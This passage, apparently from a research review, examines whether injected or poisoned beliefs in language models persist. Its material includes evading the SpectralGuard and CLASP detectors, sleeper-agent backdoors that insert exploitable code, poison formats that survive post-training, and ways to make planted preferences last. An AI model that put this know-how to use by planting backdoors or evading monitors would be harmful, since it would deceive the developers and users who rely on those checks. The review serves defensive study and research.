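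In a second, more suggestive experiment, Le Mercier and colleagues compared prompt injections with and without an opening passage that resembled their triggers. The passage raised the attack success rate on Jamba from 49% to 74%. It also raised the rate from 40% to 51% on Llama-3.1, a Transformer with 8 billion parameters, but lowered it from 27% to 17% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The larger increase for Jamba fits the theory that a damaged state makes an injection more effective. But the smaller Llama also became easier to attack, so part of Jamba's increase probably has another cause.

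### Two detectors

This kind of erasure happens inside the model, so a defender can watch for it there. Two detectors appeared in March 2026. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) tracks the spectral radius of A(t), which for Mamba is the largest of the factors that multiply the stored numbers. If even the largest factor is small, the model is forgetting everything quickly. The first version watches one layer and raises an alarm when the spectral radius falls below a threshold. The full version feeds measurements from all 24 layers of a small Mamba model into a classifier.

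The table shows how both versions performed. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Layers watched | Attacker | Attacks caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ignores the detector | 70% | 67% | 0.619 |
| One | Evades the threshold | 30% | 32% | 0.370 |
| All 24 | Ignores the detector | 98% | 6% | 0.961 |
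| All 24 | Evades the threshold | 96% | 6% | 0.950 |
| All 24 | Imitates normal values in every layer | 80% | 10% | 0.842 |

When attackers knew about the full version of the defence, one in five of their attacks got past it, compared with one in 50 when they didn't. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested weakened much more than this, but Bonetto designed the adaptive attacks on this defence himself and ran them only on a model with 130 million parameters.

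Bonetto argues that an attacker can't fully succeed, because keeping the spectral radius high also preserves the memory, which defeats the attack's purpose. This doesn't follow from his theorem, which shows only that a low spectral radius makes memory short. Suppose that 99 of 100 stored numbers keep 30% of their value at each token and one keeps 98%. The spectral radius is 0.98, which looks normal, but after ten tokens the 99 numbers retain only 0.0006% of their old content. Bonetto acknowledges elsewhere that attacks on selected parts of the state could evade the detector, and that his guarantee rests on an assumption he has tested but not proved.

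Some of his data also need independent checking. The hostile examples in his tests on models of different sizes were texts with shuffled words. On the small model, their average spectral radius was 0.9090, compared with 0.9086 for ordinary text. A detector could learn to recognise shuffled text without detecting any loss of memory. He also reports that the 130-million-parameter model solved 61% of a set of school mathematics problems before the attack, which is implausibly high for a model that small.

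The other detector, from *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026), runs a separate copy of Mamba over a document before the main model reads it. Hostile tokens produce unusual activity in certain parts of Mamba's layers, and a classifier built from decision trees is trained to recognise the pattern. The system can remove a flagged document or send it to a person before it changes the main model's state.

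Le Mercier and colleagues tested CLASP on 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: the original, one with hostile triggers added, and one with harmless text of similar form in the same places. CLASP's F1 score for whole documents was 99.3% when training had included the same triggers in other résumés. The researchers then divided their 15 triggers into three groups of similar ones and left one group out of training at a time. The scores on the omitted groups were 94.3%, 98.3% and 82.2%. Even the lowest is well above chance, which suggests that CLASP learns something more general than the wording of particular triggers. But the researchers state that they ran no adaptive attack against CLASP, so the 99.3% score is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who optimises a trigger to look normal.

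### Beliefs after ten rounds of argument

In an attention-based chatbot, the adversarial sentence stays in the conversation, so the shift fades only if the model gives that sentence less weight as the conversation goes on.

Geng and colleagues measured how far ordinary argument shifts a model's beliefs. They asked each model a question, had it talk with another model for up to ten rounds, and then asked the question again. Of the 60 questions, half were moral dilemmas and half were borderline safety requests on which the two models had disagreed. In debates, each model defended a side. In persuasion tests, one model tried to change the other's mind with an assigned technique, such as presenting relevant facts or appealing to empathy. They measured behaviour by giving the model a task in which each available action implied a position.

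| Model | Answers changed by debate | Answers changed by facts | Actions changed by debate | Actions changed by facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4% |

The persuasion tests were repeated on GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet with conversations of different lengths. The models' stated answers changed in the early rounds and then mostly levelled off, while changes in their behaviour kept growing as the conversation lengthened. A defender who monitors only the stated answers might conclude after round four that the shift has stopped, even though its effect on behaviour is still increasing.

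Reading produced smaller changes. After reading up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its survey answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The changes increased with the amount read for some conservative texts, but for progressive texts they usually came early or not at all.

In a follow-up test, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences in the reading that were closest in meaning to each survey topic. On a small set of topics and conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answers in 90% of cases, both with the full text and with the 200 closest sentences masked. Results for other texts and numbers of masked sentences varied without a clear pattern. If the Grok 4 result holds more widely, a filter can't prevent a shift just by removing the passages that discuss the subject, because the rest of the text also shifts the model's answers.

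These figures measure how easily the models changed their answers, not how easily an attacker could corrupt them, because the other model argued openly and had no hostile goal. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since a model that wrongly refuses a harmless request should give way to a good argument. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes between chatbot users revising their beliefs because of new evidence and drifting because the conversation keeps nudging them. Its benchmark logs the evidence introduced in each session so that researchers can separate revision from drift, whereas Geng and colleagues' percentages combine the two.

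Comparing answers before and after a conversation also counts changes due to chance. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and the other 30%, two independent attempts will disagree 42% of the time without any persuasion. Chance between two options can't fully explain rates as high as GPT-5's, but it could account for a good deal of the lower rates in the table.

Geng and colleagues asked their questions immediately after the conversation, and they say they can't tell from their results whether the changes would have lasted. The models date from 2025 and their makers have since released successors, so the exact percentages are out of date.

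### Beliefs that settle without new evidence

Another way to study persistence is to give a model no new information and see whether its beliefs stay put. Probability theory has a standard for this, the martingale property:

expected value of b(t+k), given everything so far = b(t)

A person's belief may change, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction. Suppose a doctor thinks a diagnosis is 50% likely to be correct and orders a test that will either raise that probability to 80% or lower it to 20%. If both results are equally likely, the expected probability after the test is still 50%. If the doctor expected it to be 70%, they would have reason to put the probability at 70% now.

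In *From Drift to Coherence* (June 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues applied this test to multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question many times in a row, adding each answer to the text it read before giving the next. They could read the probability of each option directly from the model. Since the model received no new outside information, the average probabilities over many runs should have stayed level. Instead, they drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled.

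This is encouraging because it suggests that small errors need not keep growing as a model reads its own output. But an average that stays level is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. If half the runs end up certain of one answer and half certain of another, the average can stay at 50% throughout even though every run moves a long way.

The belief a model settles on can also be less accurate than the one it started with. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama got 78.0% right when Kim and colleagues asked each question once in the normal way, but only 50.0% of the answers it settled on after repeated answering were right. On two other tests, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 62.6% and from 61.2% to 46.0%.

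Kim and colleagues found two remedies. The simpler one is to put a few normal, independently drawn answers into the prompt before the repeated answering begins. With five of these seed answers, the drift shrank and accuracy on the common-sense questions returned to 78.0%. The result also shows how much a few lines can influence the model when they look like its own past answers. An attacker who could forge such lines might use them to shift the model in the opposite direction, although these experiments involve no attacker.

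The second remedy fine-tunes the model so that its first answer already matches what it would settle on. Let p(k) be the average probabilities k answers ahead. For an earlier step k₁ and a later step k₂, training minimises

loss = H(p(k₂), p(k₁))

where H, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The program holds the later probabilities fixed and adjusts the earlier ones towards them. This reduced drift on all three tests, for both Llama and a second model, OLMo-3-7B. Combined with seed answers, it kept accuracy about as high as asking once.

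The fine-tuning wouldn't remove a planted belief. If a hostile sentence is in the conversation from the start, it influences both the earlier and the later probabilities. The two can then agree perfectly, which minimises the loss, even though both are wrong. Kim and colleagues note that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct. Consistency training, by contrast, can penalise the shift that the hostile sentence causes.

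The martingale property is even a reason to expect the shift not to fade. Suppose a hostile text raises a model's probability for a false claim from 50% to 80%. If the model satisfies the property, it predicts that its probability 20 steps later will still be 80% on average. A predictable return to 50% would violate the property, because the model should then have returned to 50% at once. Like the ideal observer with ρ = 1, a coherent model has no built-in tendency to recover, so recovery has to come from honest evidence that the model didn't expect.

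### Which planted content lasts

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, August 2026) comes closer to measuring d(t) after an attack. Wang planted four kinds of content in Llama-3.1-8B's context, continued with unrelated turns, and tested whether the content still affected the model's answers, as judged by another language model. The table shows the share of ten runs in which the content had an effect, and the range of true rates compatible with the result at turn 10.

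| Planted content | At once | At turn 10 | 95% confidence interval at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact about something well known | 0% | 0% | 0–28% |
| Preference, such as for one programming language | 100% | 100% | 72–100% |
| Instruction | 100% | 100% | 72–100% |
| Personal style, such as a sign-off | 90% | 10% | 2–40% |

Only the style faded, since the model corrected the false fact from the start. Wang suggests that a model can check a factual claim against what it learned in training, but has nothing to check a preference against. This explanation is plausible and fits GPT-4o-mini, which also rejected the false facts. It doesn't fit two versions of Qwen2.5-coder, which accepted them and still held them in a longer test of 20 turns.

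The lasting preference is the closest match to Microsoft's example of the finance chief, since recommending one cloud provider doesn't contradict any fact the model has firmly learned. But the experiment covered only ten turns, with only ten runs per cell. It also can't distinguish a preference that persists because the planted text is still in the model's input from one that persists through the model's own replies. One of Wang's methods puts the planted text into the model's standing instructions, which the model normally processes again before every reply. Deleting that text may end the preference, unless the preference also survives in the model's own replies.

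Wang tried to get models to notice the contamination themselves. When a model reviewed its answer inside the same conversation, the results ranged from a 45% reduction to a 14% increase in contaminated answers. When a separate call to the same model reviewed the answer without the contaminated conversation, contamination fell on all eight models tested, by between 20% and 79%, with a median of 36.5%. Comparing answers with those from before the attack removed nearly all contamination on seven of the eight models, but a defender rarely has a set of correct answers to compare with. The separate check worked best on false facts and less well on preferences, which were among the kinds of content that lasted longest.

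Contamination can grow when several agents work in sequence. Wang tested a chain of a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator, and found contaminated output in 40% of cases at the first stage and 75% at the last. Each agent treats the previous one's output as part of its task, so at every handover another agent may adopt a claim that a single agent might have dropped.

### When fading is likely

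Whether a shift fades depends partly on whether the model can still access the hostile input. A contracting hidden state loses that input permanently, whereas later text in a conversation can only dilute it. A simplified picture of attention shows why. Suppose a model divides its attention between one hostile passage and 99 others, giving each a weight proportional to exp(s), where s measures how relevant the passage seems to the current question. If all the scores are equal, the hostile passage gets 1% of the weight. If a later question raises its score by 7, its weight rises to 92%. A shift that seems to have faded can therefore return when someone asks about the relevant subject. The false memories that Pulipaka and colleagues planted behaved the same way across sessions.

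The shift is therefore most likely to fade when the hostile text has left the conversation, the model's own replies haven't repeated it, and honest evidence on the same subject keeps arriving. Fading is also more likely if the claim contradicts something the model knows well. An attacker can avoid most of these conditions by targeting a preference instead of a checkable fact, picking a subject on which little other evidence will appear, and getting the model to restate the claim in its own words. The average amount of fading on ordinary topics would then be a poor guide to the worst case.

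Mamba's hidden state poses a different problem for the defender, because the attacker can choose when to lower ρ. A network whose factors didn't depend on the input would be immune to that attack, but it would lose the selective memory that designers built Mamba to provide. As a compromise, the defender could set a minimum value for some of the factors so that no single token could erase everything, but anything hostile in the protected part would also last longer.

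### An experiment that would decide

Each existing study leaves out something needed to answer the question. Geng and colleagues used long arguments but stopped measuring at the end of the conversation. Kim and colleagues followed beliefs over time but did not include an attack. Wang used long arguments and followed beliefs over time, but on a small scale and without separating the text from its effects.

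A decisive experiment would start with many pairs of identical conversations, then add a hostile passage to one conversation in each pair and a harmless passage of the same length to the other. Both would continue with the same unrelated material for 100 turns or more. At intervals, the researchers would copy each conversation and question the model in the copy, because asking in the original would add the model's stated belief to the text. They would record stated answers, probabilities and actions separately.

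The pairs would fall into three groups. The hostile passage would stay in the conversation in the first group, while the software would delete only the passage in the second and both the passage and the model's replies in the third. If the shift disappears in the second group, the passage was sustaining it, and trimming old text is a real defence. If it disappears only in the third, the model's replies had come to sustain it. If it fades in the first group too, the passage is losing influence without any deletion, and researchers can estimate the rate. For example, if a shift falls from 40 to 20 percentage points in ten turns, ρ is about 0.93 per turn.

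Half the conversations in each group should also include honest corrections, to find out how much evidence it takes to reverse a shift. The experiment would need far more than ten runs per condition, because detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 60% four times out of five takes about 390 runs per condition.

Finally, an adaptive attacker should choose the passages for their effect at turn 100. An attack optimised for the next reply may fade only because nobody designed it to last. For a Mamba-style model, the same experiment would work with a trigger in place of the passage and questions about the text before the trigger. Giving half of the attacked models the original text again would then show whether the trigger had only erased old information or had also damaged the model's ability to take in new information.

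## Whether later training removes a shift stored in the weights

Software can trim a conversation or restore an old copy of a memory, but a false belief in a model's weights is not a separate entry that can be deleted. Developers mostly have to hope that later training corrects it. They first pre-train a language model on a large amount of web text, then post-train it on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples that turns it into an assistant. The clean data in later stages sometimes removes what an attacker planted earlier, and sometimes leaves the planted behaviour in place but makes it harder to find. Which of these happens depends a good deal on whether the behaviour needs a trigger.

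### What clean data does to a planted behaviour

Training lowers a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its data. For each batch of examples, the program calculates the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights θ a small step the other way:

θ → θ − ηg

where η is the learning rate. A poisoned example changes the weights by the same rule as any other. It makes the attacker's chosen output more likely in similar contexts.

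Let B be the loss on the attacker's behaviour, which is low when the attack works, and let h be its gradient. One small step on clean data changes B by about

−η(g · h)

Clean training raises B, and so weakens the planted behaviour, if g and h point in roughly opposite directions. It has no effect if they are at right angles, and it strengthens the attack if they point in similar directions.

With a rare trigger, the two gradients are often nearly perpendicular. In a simple model, the log-odds of misbehaving are a + wt, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. The gradient for w is proportional to t, so an example without the trigger doesn't change w. In real networks, a trigger shares weights with other words and behaviours, so clean training can also weaken its effect by accident. Weight decay shrinks unused weights too, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and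 a decay coefficient of 0.1, it removes only about 1% of a weight in 10,000 steps.

A false belief that needs no trigger also affects the model's output on clean inputs, so every clean example on the subject helps correct it. Suppose the model gives a false claim a probability of 95%, and the learning rate is 0.1. About 40 contrary examples lower the probability to 50%, and another 210 lower it to 5%. But this requires clean data that covers the subject, so a false belief about an obscure supplier may get no more correction than one tied to a rare trigger.

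### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that later training may not remove a shift stored in the weights is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it, they deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the next. Three kinds of safety training then failed to reliably remove the behaviour: supervised fine-tuning (in which a model imitates good answers), reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training.

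Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. Testers who don't know a trigger can only find prompts that resemble it, and training the model to behave well on those prompts can merely narrow the range of cases in which it misbehaves. Later tests then find less misbehaviour, although the real trigger still works. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety.

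Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors after pre-training, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Few outsiders could fine-tune a company's model this way, but anyone can put text on the web.

### Poison in pre-training text

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested what an attacker could achieve through web text alone. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison, then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

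| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Persisted through post-training? |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | Not measurably |
| Favouring a product or making a false comparison | No | Yes |

Safety training may have removed the third behaviour because it includes many harmful requests paired with refusals, which directly train the model against that behaviour. But these models may also have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly, since the trigger often made them incoherent.

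For a large model, 0.1% of the training text is more than most attackers could supply, but they may need far less. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using poisoned documents to make them produce gibberish when they saw a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, though 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

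This is roughly what we would expect if clean text barely affects the weights behind a trigger, since adding more clean text then wouldn't dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution that does occur.

They then tested whether clean training removes a backdoor, and the results varied with the kind of training:

- They gave a model with 6.9 billion parameters a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Further pre-training on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly. Meanwhile, the model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so the backdoor became harder to find.
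- They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. After another 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero.
- They trained models with the German trigger to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%.

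The second result counts against the simple model with a and w, since the harmless examples contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests. In the third test, the examples also lacked the trigger but opposed the exact behaviour it produced. A defender who doesn't know what an attacker has planted couldn't target the examples so precisely. Souly and colleagues say they did not test realistic post-training.

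### Backdoors that survive the whole process

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They trained models from scratch with 0.1% poison, then turned them into agents through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The poison taught the agents to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a kind of ordinary text that could occur naturally in the victim's own requests.

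The table shows the share of prompts on which the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The last two stages made almost no difference. Larger models also retained more of the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the final rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer would not have noticed the backdoor from those tests.

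The form of the poison had a large effect. Some documents imitated chats in which an assistant ran the command, while others stated the connection between trigger and command as fact, in prose. With the ordinary trigger, the final rate was 3.2% for the imitation chats and 92.7% for the factual prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that the chats teach a pattern of response, which later chats overwrite, while the prose teaches a belief that later training never contradicts. The prose documents also came in more styles (50 instead of 20), so variety may explain part of the difference.

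When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger. An attacker therefore can't assume that 250 documents will be enough for every behaviour. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, though, and results vary a lot between runs. At the full poisoning rate of 0.1%, one run reached 20.0%, while the average of three runs was 10.5%.

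### Removing a backdoor on purpose

Defenders can also train a model to remove backdoors. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a method that doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the original backdoor.

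Across 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the rest survived fully or partly, and with others the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's action. After the second step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them, but the full procedure still cleared 19 of 21. Traces of the original trigger remained visible inside a cleaned model even though it behaved normally.

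These are good results, but Huang and colleagues did not design the original backdoors to survive later training, and attackers can design ones that do. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes attacks that align the backdoor's gradient with the gradient of ordinary tasks. In the formula above, g · h is then positive, so each clean step strengthens the backdoor. A removal method that succeeds against ordinary backdoors could fail against these, just as many filters failed once attackers adapted to them.

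If the defender has already found the trigger, a direct edit to the weights may work better than more training. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare a model's average activations with and without the trigger to find a direction b, a vector of length 1, that carries the backdoor. The basic edit to a weight matrix W is

W → W − b(bᵀW)

after which W can't add anything to the activations along b. This edit alone also made the model answer more harmful requests, because b overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse them. The full method, NEEDLE, therefore protects four refusal directions. It had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared, including 0% for attacks that insert malicious code. The remaining difficulty is finding the trigger, and ordinary testing is unlikely to do that.

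Removing a shift can also damage useful abilities. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two defences on backdoors that make a model express biased views. CROW, which changes the weights, was more likely to reduce the model's general knowledge than CleanGen, which only replaces suspicious words as the model writes.

### False beliefs without a trigger

Most of this evidence concerns behaviour that appears only with a trigger, but the false belief in Microsoft's example needs no trigger. Fewer experiments have tested beliefs of this kind, and their results are less consistent.

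In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, when poison made up 0.1% of the text.

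| Model size (parameters) | After pre-training | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Larger models generally kept less of the preference after fine-tuning but more of the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted. This supports the idea that ordinary training corrects a general belief more easily than a triggered behaviour. However, Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences and false comparisons persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, even after DPO.

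Repetition may explain part of the disagreement. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short texts for each pair of companies. For their largest model, 0.1% of the training text is about 52 million tokens, so each text must have appeared thousands of times. The model may have learned the wording more than the preference. An attacker who writes varied documents, as Hu and colleagues did, might plant a belief that lasts longer.

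Other untriggered effects of pre-training can last through later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI in the pre-training data affected how well-behaved a model was, and that the effect persisted through post-training. The effect also stayed about the same when the researchers trained the models further on multiple-choice questions and programming. The study didn't involve an attack, but it shows that harmless later training doesn't necessarily remove a general tendency.

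A model's ability to spot fabricated documents offers little protection when it is trained on them. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B rated many fabricated documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Rewriting the training data also works less well against false claims than against cruder poisoning. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text, the signal for gibberish disappeared, but about two-thirds of the false claims remained.

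Inspecting a model's activations may help detect a planted belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) planted false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes, by fine-tuning on 40,000 documents per fact. The training left a visible bias towards the planted subject in the activations. Mixing in unrelated text made the bias smaller, so an attacker could use it to avoid detection, but it also affected how strongly the model held the false belief.

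### Beliefs passed from one model to another

Replacing a poisoned model doesn't help if the new model learns from the old one's output. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, they told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. The numbers contained no mention of cats for a filter to catch, but a "student" model trained only on them sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal.

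Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs on the numbers respond to small changes in the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. One step of training the student to match the teacher, using squared error, moves its weights by an amount proportional to

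JᵀJΔ

The component of this step along Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore tends to move towards the teacher's weights, whatever the data is about. If the two models started from unrelated weights, Δ isn't small, so the argument doesn't apply.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. If that is right, accidental transfer is less of a risk for developers who train all of a model's weights. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works.

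A deliberate attacker may not need either condition. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning into a poisoning attack, which they report works regardless of which model produces the data and which learns from it. The attack still worked against all 11 defences they applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. It could also plant behaviour that a password triggers. They recommend inspecting the trained model as well as the data.

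Over several generations, the ratio of each model's shift to its teacher's plays the same role as ρ in the error recursion. This ratio could exceed 1 if developers select training data that the old model scores highly and the old model gives higher scores to text that agrees with its false belief.

### Models that learn while in use

In test-time adaptation, a system keeps adjusting its weights to the inputs it receives from users, so any user can supply training data. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) showed that a small share of poisoned inputs could make adaptive image classifiers much less accurate. The classifiers remained vulnerable even if they had first adapted to normal inputs.

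*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) found that the danger was smaller under more realistic assumptions. An attacker without access to other users' data had difficulty harming the model's performance on that data, especially when the system used a running average of its weights. If the average keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step, a bad update that lasts for one step moves it by a thousandth of the update's size. But an attacker who keeps the current weights displaced for 1,000 steps moves the average by 63% of the displacement, and the average then takes about 700 steps to lose half the shift.

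Language models can adapt in a similar way. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) considers models that update their weights from users' questions alone, so the attacker supplies no answers for the model to imitate. The attacker sends gradually escalating questions, which affect both the conversation and the weights, so deleting the conversation would remove only part of the shift.

Some methods reset the adapted weights after each answer, which prevents any shift from carrying over but also discards what the model has learned. A developer could instead keep separate adapted weights for each user. An attacker's questions could then no longer affect other users, but a user who pastes a hostile document into a question could still change their own copy.

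## Where the proofs stop applying to deep networks

Neither forgetting nor later training reliably removes a belief shift, so a proof that no large shift can occur would be valuable. Existing certificates prove this under assumptions about the attacker, the model and its environment. Most of these assumptions fail for a chatbot or an AI agent, although some of the failures can be partly fixed.

### Persuasion has no agreed distance

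Certificates need a precise limit on what the attacker can change. Existing ones cover small changes to numbers, swaps between similar words, or a limited amount of bad training data. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) warn that formal verification often fails to cover the full range of real-world changes. The gap is especially wide for persuasion and injected text, because researchers have no agreed way to measure how far a hostile paragraph is from an honest one.

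The number of changed words doesn't measure how much a text's meaning has changed. Adding "not" to "the supplier passed its audit" reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word without altering what the sentence means. A certificate guaranteeing that no single added word could change the model's answer would therefore require the model to ignore an added "not" even when it was true.

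A certificate also has to limit what the attacker can write on a web page, because an answer that stays the same whatever the page contains doesn't depend on the page.

A partial repair is to limit the number of hostile sources instead of their wording, as the voting certificates for poisoned training data do. Suppose an assistant reads 11 web pages separately, answers the user's question from each one, and reports the majority answer. If eight pages lead to "yes" and three to "no", an attacker who rewrites two pages can at most reduce the majority to six against five. The reported answer stays "yes" however persuasive the two pages are. But the assistant can no longer combine facts from different pages, and an attacker who publishes many pages can still win the vote.

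### How bounds become too loose

Even when the threat model fits, a method may fail to certify a network that is in fact safe. Consider a block of two layers that turns the inputs x₁ and x₂ into the outputs y₁ and y₂:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1000)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1000)

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/2 − 1000

y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/2

ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. Here the constant 1000 keeps both sums positive, so ReLU has no effect and the block returns its inputs, y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂.

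Suppose the attacker can set each input anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, so that each output also ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. Interval bound propagation correctly finds that h₁ and h₂ each lie between 999.8 and 1000.2, but then concludes that y₁ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. This range is twice as wide as the true one because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. They can't both reach 1000.2 at once, since h₁ reaches it only when x₂ = 0.1 and h₂ only when x₂ = −0.1.

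The error doubles with every further block:

| Blocks in a row | True range of each output | Range from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.1 | ±0.2 |
| 5 | ±0.1 | ±3.2 |
| 10 | ±0.1 | ±102.4 |

A recurrent network that applies the block once per step has the same problem with length. Its true ρ in the error recursion is 1, but the intervals grow as if it were 2.

Using Euclidean distance solves the problem in this example. The first layer multiplies every distance by √2 and the second divides it by √2, so the bound stays exact at any depth. This works because each layer scales all directions equally. In general, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid bound, but it can be very loose. If one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next does the opposite, the product of their constants is 4, even though the two layers together leave every input unchanged.

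Verifiers can also calculate tighter bounds, but this takes more computing time. Finding the exact answer for a general network is NP-hard, so no known method keeps computing time manageable in the worst case. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, therefore combined a fast, loose verifier with a slow, tighter one, and used the second only on images that the first couldn't certify. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, the fast verifier certified 14% of images and the slow one 22%. Together they certified 36% in 72 minutes, while the slow verifier alone took 156. The combination certified more images than the slow verifier partly because the slow one failed to finish its calculation for some images.

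At most 48% of the images could have been robust, so up to 12% may have been robust but uncertified. Mu and Lim point out that a failed certificate does not show whether an attack exists. Maleki and Adibi note that a network trained against one kind of bound can do badly when a verifier uses another. A low certified accuracy may therefore be due to the verifier as much as the network.

### Smoothing in high dimensions

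Randomised smoothing avoids these layer-by-layer calculations, but it has trouble with attackers who can change every part of an input slightly. Its radius R limits Euclidean distance. If the attacker can change each of d numbers by up to ε, the total distance can reach ε√d, so the certificate covers the attack only if

ε ≤ R/√d

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives the same rule. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so √d is about 388. The radius of 0.64 from the earlier example allows a change of 0.0016 per number, which is less than half of one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

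Tests of adversarial training often allow eight levels, and certifying against that would require an R of about 12.2. Even if the classifier gave the same answer for every one of 1,000 noisy copies, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 5. The range from black to white is 1, so no classifier could read an image with that much noise.

A different kind of noise doesn't help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered attackers whose total change is measured by

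(|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + …)^(1/p)

where the δs are the changes to individual numbers. Euclidean distance is the case p = 2, and as p grows, the measure approaches the largest single change. They proved that for p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to

1/d^(1/2 − 1/p)

for a large class of noise distributions that treat every number independently. Gaussian noise is already within a constant factor of the best in an important subclass.

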